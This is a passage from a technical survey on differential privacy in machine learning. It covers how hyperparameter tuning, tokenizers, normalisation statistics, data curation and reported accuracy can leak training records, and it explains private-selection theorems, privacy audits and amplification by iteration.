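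The choice of a setting also carries little information. Picking one candidate out of 100 conveys at most 6.6 bits, whereas the weights contain millions of numbers. A single scan among a million will also rarely change which candidate wins. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, argue for counting the runs but agree that hyperparameters are a "narrow channel" for private information.

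Counting every use of the data may be impossible. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has worked with a dataset for years and picks starting values that are "probably pretty good". Those values depend on the data, but nobody can calculate an ε for the engineer's memory. A rule that counted only formal searches would favour this engineer over a newcomer who tests each setting and logs the results. Counting is also difficult because datasets in industry change constantly as people join, leave and update their records.

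Researchers who compare algorithms have another reason to leave hyperparameter search out of ε. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) omits it because the search would add the same privacy loss to every method compared, and because noise in the selection would make the comparison less accurate. The paper acknowledges that this omission would be unacceptable in a real application, so its reasoning doesn't apply to the hospital, whose data come from actual patients.

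### The case for counting everything

Differential privacy is a property of a whole procedure, from the data to the output. T_h denotes private training with setting h, h(D) is the setting the hospital picks after working with dataset D, and D′ is D without Maria's scan. The usual proof covers T_h for any fixed h, so it compares T_h(D) with T_h(D′), using the same setting both times. But the hospital releases T_h(D) with h = h(D), and without Maria's scan it would have released T_h(D′) with h = h(D′). If her scan changes the setting, the proof does not cover that pair.

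For example, the hospital might compare an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one on its own patients. Suppose the comparison is deterministic, and the hospital chooses 50 layers only because the data includes Maria's unusual scan. Anyone can count the layers in the published file. An attacker who has the other patients' records can work out that the hospital would have chosen 18 layers without her, and so knows for certain that she was a patient. The comparison therefore can't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε unless δ is 1. Although the hospital never released the 18-layer network and the choice conveyed only one bit, that bit was enough to reveal whether Maria was a patient.

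This worst case shows that keeping the losing candidates secret isn't enough to make the choice private, though it doesn't show that ordinary tuning leaks much. The post-processing rule doesn't apply, because it covers only computations that make no further use of the records, and the hospital used its patients' scans to compare the networks.

The strict view still allows tuning, as long as the curator also chooses the settings privately and adds the ε of that choice to the ε of training. In what Mohapatra and colleagues call "honest" selection, the curator fixes a total privacy budget at the start and all the candidates share it. Under ordinary composition, the privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of candidates, so they recommend a private version of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its own step sizes and needs less tuning. *DP-HYPE* (2025) proposes a method for federated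 learning in which each participant tests the settings on its own data and votes. The privacy loss of this method doesn't depend on the number of settings.

The engineer's memory is a real difficulty for this view because it makes even an honest total incomplete. But that incompleteness seems a poor reason to leave a search out of the total when every run is in the log.

### What each step passes to the release

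A search over settings is one of several ways patients' records can influence the release outside DP-SGD. The steps below differ a lot in how much they can reveal.

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend first training without noise at clipping lengths such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and keeping the smallest one that hardly reduces accuracy. The engineers then add noise and search for a learning rate. If they do this on patients' scans, the noiseless runs have no finite ε, so composition cannot give a finite total that includes them. Only the clipping length and learning rate carry over to the final run, and over a wide range accuracy depends mainly on their product. Because the grid is so coarse, a single scan will almost never change which values are chosen, though no theorem guarantees this.

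Hyperparameter choices also affect how much the final model leaks. According to *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025), following the usual advice for improving accuracy at a fixed ε (larger batches, higher learning rates, more steps) also worsens privacy measured in experiments. An engineer who tunes only for accuracy may therefore pick a leakier model without any change in the reported ε.

The published file reveals the model's architecture, including the exact number and type of layers. A choice between two designs conveys one bit, but an automated search may try many designs, using each result to choose the next. Ordinary composition still covers such a search if every trial is private. Some tighter bounds for tuning don't, because they assume that the trials are chosen independently of earlier results.

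**Early stopping and choice of checkpoint.** The standard DP-SGD analysis covers every checkpoint, so the hospital can choose any of them without further privacy loss for the training patients if it compares them on other data. Comparing them on the training scans counts as a new use of those scans. Ponomareva and colleagues advise fixing the maximum number of passes over the data first and setting the noise to match. The hospital may then stop early, but if it trains past the maximum because accuracy is still improving, each further step raises ε.

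A tokenizer splits text into tokens for a language model. Developers usually build its vocabulary by finding strings that are common in a large body of text. If the hospital built one from its clinical notes, the vocabulary would depend on those notes without any added noise, and the hospital would have to publish it because the model cannot run without it. An unusual surname that appears throughout one patient's long file could become a token. With tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, a vocabulary can reveal far more than a learning rate can. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend either building the tokenizer privately and counting that use of the data against the privacy budget, or using one trained on different, public data.

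**Normalisation statistics.** Many image networks use *batch normalisation*, which rescales each example by the mean and variance of its batch. The network keeps running averages of these values for use after training, and these are released with the weights. DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients but not to these averages. Batch normalisation also undermines clipping, as contrastive learning does, because one scan affects every gradient in its batch. The hospital could compute the statistics on public images, or add noise to the statistics and count the privacy loss. It would be simpler to use layer or group normalisation, which processes each example separately. Opacus, a widely used library for private training, doesn't allow batch normalisation.

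Some data filters don't weaken the privacy guarantee. If the hospital rejects every scan below a fixed sharpness, it judges each scan on its own, so two datasets that differ in one record still differ in at most one after filtering. This may not hold when the filter compares records with each other. If the hospital rejects the blurriest 5% of scans, adding Maria's scan can change whether somebody else's stays in. Removing near-duplicates can have a larger effect, because one scan may link several others into a group from which the hospital keeps only one. The filtered datasets then differ in several records, and the guarantee for a single record no longer applies directly.

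**Accuracy figures and learning curves** also release information about the private data. If the hospital reports accuracy on 10,000 held-out scans, one scan can change the figure by 0.01 percentage points. An attacker who has the other 9,999 can run them through the public model and work out whether it classified the last one correctly. Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 would hide this and shift the reported accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on average. Mohapatra and colleagues state that curators must measure validation accuracy privately, but they left the noise out of their own experiments for simplicity, since this step adds little privacy loss compared with training.

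A learning curve is harder to protect because it reports a value at many points during training. It also usually shows the average loss. The loss on one badly misjudged scan has no upper limit, so the curator has to cap each scan's loss before adding noise. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) caps each example's validation loss at 5 for this reason.

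### Whose records the tuning uses

The cost of tuning also depends on whose data the hospital uses to train the candidates and whose it uses to score them.

| Candidates trained on | Candidates scored on | Extra cost to the training patients | Cost to the held-out patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | Public data | None | None |
| Training patients | Public data | Every candidate run | None |
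| Training patients | Held-out patients | Every candidate run | The scoring |
| Training patients | Training patients | Every candidate run and the scoring | None |
| Held-out patients | Held-out patients | None | Every candidate run and the scoring |

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend tuning on public data where possible, or using sensible default settings. The public data must resemble the private data, and Mohapatra and colleagues object that such data may be scarce or nonexistent in the fields where privacy matters.

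A held-out set solves only part of the problem, though engineers often assume it solves all of it. Papernot and Steinke note that scoring a candidate on held-out records uses none of the privacy budget for the training records. The candidates' training runs still use that budget. The people in the held-out set are also data subjects, and *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* acknowledges that its unprotected search leaks information about its validation set.

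In the last row of the table, the hospital sets aside 50,000 patients for all tuning and trains the final model on the other 950,000. Each patient's data are used in only one of the two stages, so the combined ε is the larger of the two stages' ε values. But the final model learns from fewer patients, and settings that work well for 50,000 may not be the best for 950,000.

That advantage disappears if the hospital recombines the two groups for the final run to gain accuracy from the extra data. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* does this for its comparison methods and counts the selection of the learning rate against the privacy budget. It measures the budget by μ, a parameter suited to Gaussian noise, and reserves half of μ for that selection. Because the squares of μ add up under composition, about 87% of μ remains for the final run. But the private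 selection covers only the learning rate. The researchers fixed the other settings after inspecting the combined results of an earlier search.

### How researchers and companies state ε

Ponomareva and colleagues propose a checklist for reporting a guarantee. Developers would state who is trusted, what the mechanism outputs, what counts as a record, which datasets count as neighbours, how the accounting worked, and which uses of the private data the guarantee covers. If they tuned on private data, they should give at least the guarantee for the final run, and ideally a second, weaker one that includes the tuning.

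The hospital could follow this by reporting "ε = 0.59 for the final run and 4.62 including all 100 tuning runs, both at δ = 10^-6 for a single scan", and adding that it chose the architecture from experience and did not count that choice. Readers who think only the final run needs to be counted can use the first number, and those who want the tuning runs included can use the second.

Google's engineers followed the checklist for more than twenty language models in Gboard, the company's phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports ε between 5.13 and 9.56, at δ = 10^-10, for one group of seven models, and states that these guarantees don't account for a "modest amount of hyperparameter tuning". Gboard trains on users' phones, so Google never collects the raw text as a trusted curator would, but the question of whether to count tuning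 is the same.

The Gboard team also gives a reason to think the omission does little harm. It chose the noise level from simulations on public posts from Stack Overflow, a programming site. When it tuned the learning rate and clipping length on real users, the best values were similar across models, and the team concluded that this tuning was probably unnecessary. If users in different countries and languages lead to similar settings, any one person's typing is unlikely to have determined them. This is better evidence than the word "modest", but it doesn't bound the privacy loss.

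### What VaultGemma's ε covers

The privacy guarantee for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, is carefully stated, but its scope is unclear. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 for sequences of 1,024 tokens. It also specifies the definition of neighbours, the sampling method and the accountant, which covers most of the checklist. Google's public announcement, also titled *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), gives the same ε, δ and unit. Neither document specifies whether the guarantee covers the tokenizer, the data filtering or the tuning.

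The guarantee's wording suggests that it covers only the training run. The protected unit is a sequence "after sampling and packing", meaning after Google had filtered the documents, split them into tokens and arranged the tokens into blocks of equal length. A guarantee defined this way does not cover any influence that a document had on those earlier steps.

VaultGemma's tokenizer is the clearest case. Google reused the tokenizer from Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Gemini, which has about 256,000 entries and which the technical report calls "non-private". The report doesn't identify the text used to build it. If that text overlapped with VaultGemma's training data, the vocabulary depends on some of that data without any added noise, and the ε = 2 guarantee cannot cover every step from documents to model. The practical harm is probably small, because Google had already published the same vocabulary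 with earlier Gemma models.

The tuning is harder to judge. Google chose VaultGemma's batch size and number of steps using *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to the results of many smaller training runs to predict the loss of a larger one. For each combination of model size and noise level, the team trained seven models with different learning rates, fitted a parabola to their final losses and took the learning rate at its lowest point as the best. It also trained each configuration for five different numbers of steps to estimate how the loss falls with longer training. The resulting formula predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%.

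The method comes from *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), in which McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained versions of BERT, an older Google language model, on BERT's standard dataset of about 3.3 billion words. They used 324 combinations of six model sizes, 18 noise levels and three learning rates. The runs with seven learning rates were therefore a later set that Google made for VaultGemma. The technical report doesn't name the data used for those runs, which may have been BERT's dataset again or text from the 13-trillion-token collection that VaultGemma was trained on.

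The answer matters because experiments like these may provide almost no privacy themselves. To save computing power, McKenna and colleagues used batches of 1,024 examples and matched the ratio of noise to batch size that a much larger run would have. VaultGemma's final run had a noise multiplier of 0.61 and an average batch of about 518,000. At that ratio, a batch of 1,024 has a noise multiplier of about 0.0012, which is far too low for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

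If Google ran the seven-rate experiments on separate public text, they added no privacy loss for the people in VaultGemma's training data. If it ran them on VaultGemma's own training data with batches that small, ordinary composition would give no useful total for the privacy loss, even though the final run used only a few numbers from the experiments. Readers could tell which case applies if Google named the dataset.

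## How much information model selection leaks

The choice between 18 and 50 layers was a thought experiment, in which Maria's scan changed the result by assumption. Papernot and Steinke built a small dataset in which tuning really does give people away. It has 40 points in a plane, drawn from two Gaussian distributions, one per class. They trained a *support vector machine*, a classifier that separates the classes with a straight line, by minimising

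‖w‖² + α · max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b)}

over the training points. Here x is a point, y is its class (1 or −1), and w and b define the line. The first term favours a wide gap between the classes. The second penalises points that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side of the line, and the hyperparameter α sets the weight of that penalty.

They then added eight identical outliers, which belonged to one class but lay closer to the centre of the other. Raising α reduced accuracy on the original data, but with the outliers, accuracy was best at an α of around 8. Anyone who knew the original 40 points could tell from the published α whether the outliers were in the data, without looking at the line. Training the final classifier with DP would not hide this if the curator had chosen α without DP. However, the outliers made up eight of the 48 points, a far larger share than one scan in a million.

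Keeping α secret may not help either. In *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers without knowing their settings. They trained shadow models under many settings and kept the setting whose outputs looked most like the target's. Against models trained without DP, this attack did about as well as one that used the true settings. Choosing the settings that made the shadow models most accurate instead gave about a quarter of the TPR at 0.1% FPR.

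### Why the best of m runs can cost mε

Suppose the hospital trains m candidate models, each with ε-DP (δ = 0), and releases only the best. If it released all m, composition would give a total of mε. Papernot and Steinke prove that, in the worst case, releasing only the best model leaks just as much.

In the paper's example, a run produces either a good model or a bad one. The probability of a bad model is e^ε/(1 + e^ε) with Maria's scan in the data and 1/(1 + e^ε) without it. The ratio is e^ε, so a single run satisfies the guarantee exactly. The hospital releases a good model if it gets one, so it releases a bad model only when all m runs produce one. That probability is the single-run probability to the power m, so the ratio becomes e^(mε).

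With ε = 1 and ten runs, the hospital releases a bad model 4.4% of the time if Maria's scan is in the data and 0.0002% of the time if it isn't. A clinic that receives a bad model can infer that all ten runs produced bad models, even though the hospital released only one.

The revealing result becomes rare as the number of runs grows, unless ε is fairly large. A guarantee with a small δ doesn't have to cover rare events, so this example is less relevant to ordinary private training, where δ is above zero and the privacy loss under composition grows more slowly than mε. Papernot and Steinke also sketch a version in which the revealing result occurs about 37% of the time. Single runs in that version don't satisfy ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, but they still have a reasonable guarantee of the Rényi type defined below.

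### Why a random number of runs helps

In 2019, Liu and Talwar showed how to avoid this. The hospital draws the number of runs, K, at random. For each run it picks a setting at random from a fixed list, then it releases the best model. A bad model is now much weaker evidence about Maria, because K may have been small.

If the hospital in the same example instead stops after each run with probability 10%, K has a *geometric* distribution with a mean of 10. The hospital then releases a bad model 21.4% of the time with Maria's scan and 3.5% of the time without it, a ratio of about 6, compared with 22,026 for the fixed search. Liu and Talwar proved that with a geometric K, the total privacy loss is never more than 3ε, whatever the average number of runs.

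Papernot and Steinke extended this to a family of distributions with a parameter η, for which the total is (2 + η)ε. The geometric distribution has η = 1. At η = 0 the family gives the *logarithmic* distribution,

Pr[K = k] = (1 − γ)^k / (k · ln(1/γ)),

and the total falls to 2ε. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, controls the length of the search, and a smaller γ means more runs.

The lower total comes with a less reliable search. The table compares three searches that each make ten runs on average. Its last column gives the released model's average rank among all the models that a single run could have produced, calculated with Papernot and Steinke's formula.

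| Number of runs | Total, if one run satisfies ε with δ = 0 | Chance of doing only one run | Average rank of the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10ε | 0% | 91st percentile |
| Geometric, mean 10 | 3ε | 10% | 83rd percentile |
| Logarithmic, mean 10 | 2ε | 27% | 75th percentile |

Values of η below 0 bring the total under 2ε, but they make short searches so common that Papernot and Steinke found the results very poor. A total of about 2ε is probably unavoidable in general. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, cite a proof by Liu and Talwar that any tuning method of this kind must have a privacy loss of roughly 2ε if it is even weakly useful. The 3ε result is also nearly exact for its own method. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* constructs a procedure with ε = 1 for which a search whose length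 follows a geometric distribution has a true ε of 2.96.

The hospital can also draw K from a Poisson distribution, which keeps K closer to its mean. But K is sometimes zero, and the hospital must then release something that doesn't depend on the data. Papernot and Steinke tested this by tuning the learning rate of a small network for recognising handwritten digits, repeating the search 500 times. The Poisson version gave the best accuracy for a given total ε.

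### A worked calculation

The results so far assume δ = 0, which Gaussian noise can't satisfy. *Rényi DP*, the basis of one of the accounting methods used for the hospital earlier, can handle it. Let P be the distribution of the released model with Maria's scan in the data and Q the distribution without it. The Rényi divergence of order λ, for λ above 1, is

D_λ(P‖Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · ln E[(P(Y)/Q(Y))^(λ−1)],

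where Y is a random draw from P. The ratio P(Y)/Q(Y) measures how strongly a particular model Y points to Maria's presence, and a larger λ gives more weight to the most revealing models. A procedure satisfies (λ, r)-Rényi DP if the divergence is at most r for every pair of neighbouring datasets, in both directions.

Adding Gaussian noise makes r proportional to λ. If r = ρλ for every λ above 1, the procedure satisfies *ρ-zCDP* (zero-concentrated DP), so the single number ρ determines r at every such λ. The values of ρ add up when procedures are composed.

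Papernot and Steinke's main theorem concerns a run that satisfies (λ, r)-Rényi DP and also (λ̂, r̂)-Rényi DP at a second order λ̂. If K comes from the family above, releasing the best of K runs satisfies (λ, r′)-Rényi DP with

r′ = r + (1 + η)(1 − 1/λ̂)r̂ + (1 + η) · ln(1/γ)/λ̂ + ln E[K]/(λ − 1).

The first term is the privacy loss of a single run, and the other three come from the selection. The length of the search affects the total only through the logarithms of 1/γ and of E[K], the average number of runs.

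Suppose each run satisfies 0.1-zCDP and the hospital draws the number of runs, K, from the logarithmic distribution with a mean of 10. Then η = 0 and γ ≈ 0.0269, so ln(1/γ) ≈ 3.615. A (λ, r)-Rényi DP guarantee implies (ε, δ)-DP with ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1), where ln(1/δ) ≈ 13.816 at δ = 10^-6. The hospital may choose the λ and λ̂ that give the smallest ε.

- **One run.** The smallest value of 0.1λ + 13.816/(λ − 1) occurs at λ ≈ 12.75 and gives ε ≈ 2.45.
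- **Private selection.** The best orders are λ ≈ 13.70 and λ̂ ≈ 6.01. The four terms of r′ are 1.370, 0.501, 0.601 and 0.181, and the conversion adds 1.088. The total is ε ≈ 3.74.
- **Composition of ten runs.** Ten runs at ρ = 0.1 add up to ρ = 1. The smallest value of λ + 13.816/(λ − 1) is ε ≈ 8.43.

The gap widens as the search gets longer:

| What the hospital counts | ε for 10 runs | ε for 100 runs |
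|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Private selection (average number of runs) | 3.74 | 4.32 |
| Composition (fixed number of runs) | 8.43 | 33.5 |

A tighter conversion would lower all of these figures. DP-SGD fits zCDP only approximately because each step uses a random batch, but Papernot and Steinke consider the fit close enough for illustration. A hundred of the hospital's one-pass runs raised its ε from 0.59 to 4.62, a factor of about 8, compared with nearly 14 in the table, so private selection would probably help the hospital less.

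### Conditions, and ways to relax them

The theorem applies only if every candidate run is private, which rules out the noiseless runs that engineers often use to find a clipping length. The hospital also has to keep K secret, because the number of runs would no longer be random to an attacker who knew it. If K turns out to be 1 and the model is poor, the hospital can search again, but it has to count the privacy loss from both searches.

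Engineers may find it hardest to accept that they can't use earlier results to choose which settings to try. In ordinary tuning, an engineer who sees a learning rate of 0.1 beat 0.01 will try values near 0.1 next. Here, the hospital must fix its list of settings in advance and pick from it uniformly at random.

*DP-HyPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) lets the search learn from earlier runs. After each run, the method may update the probability of picking each setting by any rule, as long as every probability stays between c and C times its starting value. With δ = 0, the bound on total privacy loss becomes (2 + η)(ε + ln(C/c)). For example, if ε = 1, η = 0, C = 1.5 and c = 1/1.5, the bound rises from 2 without these updates to 3.62.

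That is a lot of privacy loss for a mild preference, and the benefit was small in the tests. At a total ε of 15, a simulated search on handwritten digits gained 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points of accuracy over random picking. Very short searches did slightly worse than random picking because adaptivity used part of the privacy budget. On a company's federated learning task, the loss fell from 0.0104 to about 0.0082, but the adaptive search had a larger total budget. Wang and colleagues point out that their ε of 15 looks large partly because it covers the whole search, and that many other papers could have reported it as 5.

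The basic theorem also assumes that every candidate satisfies the same ε. A hospital may instead know what accuracy it needs and want the smallest ε that achieves it. It could start low and double ε until the model is good enough, but the total ε can reach four times the smallest sufficient value. Ghazi and colleagues allow each candidate to have its own ε. If the released model comes from a run with ε = 1, the total ε is about 2, even if the search also tried and rejected runs with ε = 8. Their guarantee is *ex post*, meaning that the value of ε depends on which model is released. A hospital that must promise patients a figure beforehand would still have to quote about twice the largest ε among its candidates.

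A curator could also test candidates one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay, 2026) gives a method for doing this with a total ε that the curator fixes in advance. The curator runs each candidate repeatedly to estimate how often it succeeds, for instance by reaching 90% accuracy, and can use earlier rejections to choose the next candidate. The total ε does not depend on the number of repetitions.

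However, the decisions can be very coarse. Suppose each run uses a tenth of the total ε, and the hospital accepts a 5% chance of error and wants to accept any candidate that succeeds at least half the time. By the paper's formula, with the free parameter θ set to 1, the method is sure to reject the tenth candidate only if it succeeds less than about 0.5% of the time. A tenth candidate with a success rate between those two thresholds may be accepted. Chaturvedi and colleagues also prove that any method with this kind of guarantee must leave a gap that widens as the list of candidates grows, so better algorithms can narrow the gap but not close it. The method therefore seems more useful for finding a candidate that works at all than for choosing between two decent learning rates.

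*DP-HYPE*'s voting method avoids most of these restrictions in federated learning. In simulations with 250 participants, privacy noise visibly affected the choice only when ε was below 1. Letting each participant vote for more settings increased the leakage.

### Audits of the tuning step

These theorems give upper bounds on the leakage, while a privacy audit finds a lower bound by attacking the procedure and calculating how large ε must be for the attack to succeed as often as it did. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* applies this to an entire search. In each round, a coin toss determines whether the data includes a target record, and after the search an attacker guesses the result of the toss from the winning run. The attacker's error rates over many rounds give a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

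The attacker sees every noised gradient and checkpoint of the winning run, which is more than a clinic would see. In the tests below the attacker also controls the target's gradient directly. It has the full clipping length in one coordinate and zero in the others, so the attacker knows exactly where to look. The researchers tried three levels of attacker:

| ε of one run | Upper bound for the whole search | Ordinary data and scoring | Ordinary data, attacker sets the scoring rule | No other data, attacker sets the scoring rule |
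|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 0.54–0.88 | 0.52–1.11 | 1.17–1.19 |
| 2 | 3.59 | 0.99–1.41 | 0.91–1.19 | 2.09–2.36 |
| 4 | 6.79 | 1.91–2.13 | 1.74–1.99 | 4.28–4.68 |

The last three columns give the measured lower bounds across datasets and two ways of guessing. With ordinary data and scoring, these bounds stayed below even the ε of a single run. The researchers take this to suggest that counting only the final run may be safe in practice, though it is not rigorous. When the target was a natural image from a different dataset, the bounds were even smaller.

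That shortcut fails in the last column, where the training set has no records other than the target. Only the added noise hides the target there, and the measured ε exceeded that of one run every time, by up to 19%. A curator who reported ε = 1 for such a search would be wrong. The excess is small compared with what the theorem allows, but it still matters because the definition of DP covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs where one is empty.

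Letting the attacker set the scoring rule helped them surprisingly little. In the middle column, the search chose the model that best fitted the target record, or the one that had moved furthest along the target's coordinate, and the results were much like those with ordinary scoring. This is probably because each candidate is already private, so its score can't depend strongly on one record.

A more idealised audit treats each training run as a single draw from a Gaussian distribution and simulates the search ten million times. For a search averaging 1,000 runs, each with ε = 1, it showed that the true total ε can be at least 1.49. The upper bound from Papernot and Steinke's theorem was 3.24 in that case. The same researchers lowered it to 2.43 by using the whole trade-off curve of DP-SGD in the proof. The remaining gap could mean that the proof is still loose or that nobody has found the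 most revealing scoring rule. Changing the rule for part of the range cut one measured bound from 2.21 to 2.01.

All of these searches used a random number of runs, so they don't show how much information leaks when an engineer searches a fixed grid, which is much more common.

In a test closer to everyday practice, Pradhan and colleagues took image networks pretrained on public data and fine-tuned them with DP on 50 or 100 examples per class. They tuned the batch size, learning rate and clipping length either on the training images or on separate images from the same population. An attacker who saw only the final model was not significantly more successful at membership inference when the tuning had used the training images.

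This is the most relevant evidence for the hospital, and it supports counting only the final run. But the attacks on DP models fell well short of the theoretical limit at ε = 8, and attacks that weak could easily miss a small extra leak. The result is also an average over many images, which could hide a leak about an unusual record like the outliers in the first example.

### When private data only choose the training set

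A hospital could try to avoid the problem by using its patients' scans only to pick similar images from a public collection, a step called *data curation*, and training on those images instead. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski et al., 2026) shows that the chosen images, and even a model trained on them, can still reveal whose data guided the choice.

Curation can carry far more information than ordinary tuning because each decision to keep or discard an image from a public pool conveys up to one bit. The pool in these experiments held 12.8 million captioned images.

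The attacks target two curation methods. The first scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image and keeps the highest-scoring images. The second, TRAK, uses gradients to estimate how much each public image would help the model, on average, across all the private images. The attacker knows the public pool, the curation method and a list of candidate private images, and tries to determine which candidates the curator used.

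If the curator publishes the similarity scores, the attacker can often work out exactly which private image produced each one. The scores can also rule out candidates. If a public image scores 0.6 but its similarity to Maria's scan is 0.8, her scan can't have been in the private set, because otherwise the score would have been at least 0.8. Even when the attacker saw only which images the curator had kept, an iterative version of this attack identified every private image that had influenced the scores.

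Many private images had no influence because they were not the closest match for any public image. This was true of 98% of the private images in one medical dataset and 34% in a dataset of everyday objects. These images were safe from this attack, but the rest were badly exposed. Removing the most vulnerable images did not solve the problem, because others then became vulnerable.

To attack the finished model, the attacker must first plant samples in the public pool, which is possible when the pool comes from the open web. Against the similarity method, each planted sample pairs an image very close to one candidate with an unrelated caption, such as a picture of an aeroplane with a caption that mentions ratatouille. The attacker picks the image so that curation is likely to keep it only if that candidate is in the private set. If curation keeps the sample, the model learns the odd association,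 and the attacker can test for it by querying the model. TRAK penalises wrong captions, so against TRAK the attacker adds the unrelated word to a correct caption.

With 100 private satellite images and the similarity method, this attack reached a TPR of 21.4% at 1% FPR. TRAK leaked much less as the private set grew, because averaging dilutes each image's effect, but it was vulnerable when the set was small. The researchers checked separately that five planted samples leave a detectable trace among up to a million training images, then counted how often curation selected the planted samples. They did not train a new model for every test, so the 21.4% assumes that the attacker can always read the trace.

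They also built DP versions of both methods, which add noise to the similarities or to the average gradient. With 1,000 private images from CIFAR-10, the TPRs at 1% FPR were:

| Curation method | No DP | ε = 100 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the closest private image | 98.4% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| TRAK | 100% | 33.2% | 1.7% |

These rates probably come from attacks on the scores, since attacks on finished models succeeded much less often. At ε = 10, both methods were close to the 1% expected from guessing. Wahdany and colleagues do not establish how much the noise worsens the choice of training images.

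The hospital can therefore tune or train on public data without adding to its total ε only if its patients' scans played no part in choosing that data. If they did, the ε of that choice counts toward the total, even if no scan ever enters a training batch.

### An experiment on ordinary tuning

None of these studies measures how much a fixed grid search, with DP candidates and normal scoring, exposes the most unusual person in a realistic dataset. An experiment could isolate this by running the search many times with a target record and many times without it, then training the final model on the same data in both cases, always excluding the record. Any difference between the released models could come only from the choice of settings. The targets should include mislabelled and rare examples, because they are the most likely to change that choice.

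Attacking the final models may not be necessary. Let t be the largest difference that the record makes to the probability of choosing any particular group of settings. Suppose the hospital chooses its settings and then retrains from scratch with fresh noise. For any fixed setting, the final run satisfies the usual inequality with ε and δ. Switching between the distributions of settings with and without the record can change the average of any probability by at most t. The whole procedure therefore satisfies the inequality for that record with ε and δ + t. If t is 0.001, tuning can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the limit on an attacker's TPR.

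This argument doesn't cover a hospital that releases the winning candidate itself, because the search then selects a particular draw of the noise as well as a setting. Testing whether the measured ε exceeds that of one run in that case requires the full attack on released models, with the record included in both the search and the training.

Estimating t is feasible on small models. Researchers could train a model with each setting a few thousand times, with and without the record, and store the scores. Runs with different settings are independent if the scoring data stay fixed, so the researchers could recombine the stored scores to simulate many searches. They could not confirm a t as small as 10^-6 this way, and the result would hold only for the records and datasets they tested. But if t stayed below 1% even for the most unusual records in a dataset of realistic size, leaving a coarse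 grid search out of ε would do little harm in practice. If a single mislabelled scan often changed the winner, the hospital would need private selection even for a handful of learning rates.

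## Whether it matters that attackers see only the final model

The standard DP-SGD proof allows for an attacker who sees every noisy update, but the clinics download only the final weights. If those weights leak much less than the full sequence of updates, the hospital is adding more noise than it needs, which makes the model less accurate.

### How later steps can hide earlier ones

Suppose Maria's scan enters only the first batch. Clipping limits the shift it causes to C, and the noise in that step has standard deviation σC. Training then continues on other patients' scans, with fresh noise at each step. After 100 steps, the accumulated noise has standard deviation 10σC. If the shift is still C, an attacker who sees only the final weights will find it ten times harder to detect than one who saw the first update. Feldman and colleagues described this effect in 2018 and called it *privacy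 amplification by iteration*.

The shift doesn't always stay at C, because each later gradient depends on the current weights, which Maria's scan has already moved. The argument works best for a *convex* loss, which has a single valley. If the loss is also smooth and the learning rate is small enough, a gradient step never moves two sets of weights further apart, so the shift cannot grow while the noise accumulates.

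Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that under these conditions the privacy loss stops growing. In the notation of Rényi DP, their bound is

r ≲ λL²/(n²s²) · min{T, Dn/(Lη)},

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Here n is the number of records, L is the largest gradient one record can have, s is the noise in the averaged gradient, η is the learning rate and T is the number of steps. The training must also keep the weights inside a convex region of width D. Earlier analyses had T in place of the minimum, so their bounds grew for as long as training went on.

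The proof compares the last T̄ = Dn/(Lη) steps of two training runs, one with Maria's scan and one without. When those steps begin, the two sets of weights are at most D apart because both must stay within a region of diameter D. The remaining steps add their ordinary privacy loss, and their noise also masks this initial distance. The bound on the total privacy loss therefore doesn't depend on how long training had already lasted. Altschuler and Talwar also proved a matching lower bound.

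The levelling-off would come too late to help the hospital. The lower bound assumes that D is much larger than Lη, so T̄ is well above n, which is a million here. A hundred passes over the hospital's data take only 20,000 steps.

The privacy loss levels off much sooner if the training loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. T̄ then grows only with the logarithm of n. Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, reached a similar result with a different proof. In their analysis, a step that uses Maria's scan adds a fixed amount to the privacy loss, and a step that doesn't use it shrinks the privacy loss accumulated so far. For example, if each pass shrank the old privacy loss by 10% and then added 0.1, the total could never exceed 1. They note that the ordinary proof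 gives an only slightly looser bound when training converges quickly. A hospital could meet their conditions by retraining only the last layer of a public network, with a penalty on large weights, but not by training the whole network.

### Loss functions that remember every step

The loss of a deep network is not convex but has many valleys, and training can move two nearly identical sets of weights into different valleys if they lie on either side of a ridge. The tiny change that Maria's scan makes to the weights can then grow into a large difference that later noise doesn't hide.

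Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, took this to its extreme and built a loss function that makes the final weights leak as much as the whole sequence. An attacker who sees every update can do no better than score each one for how much it looks as if the target record took part, then add up the scores. Annamalai's loss function makes the training itself do this calculation. At each step, its gradient does the following:

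1. It splits the current weight into a running total, stored in the higher digits, and the newest noisy value, stored in the lower ones.
2. It calculates the score of the newest value.
3. It adds the score to the running total and erases the newest value to make room for the next.

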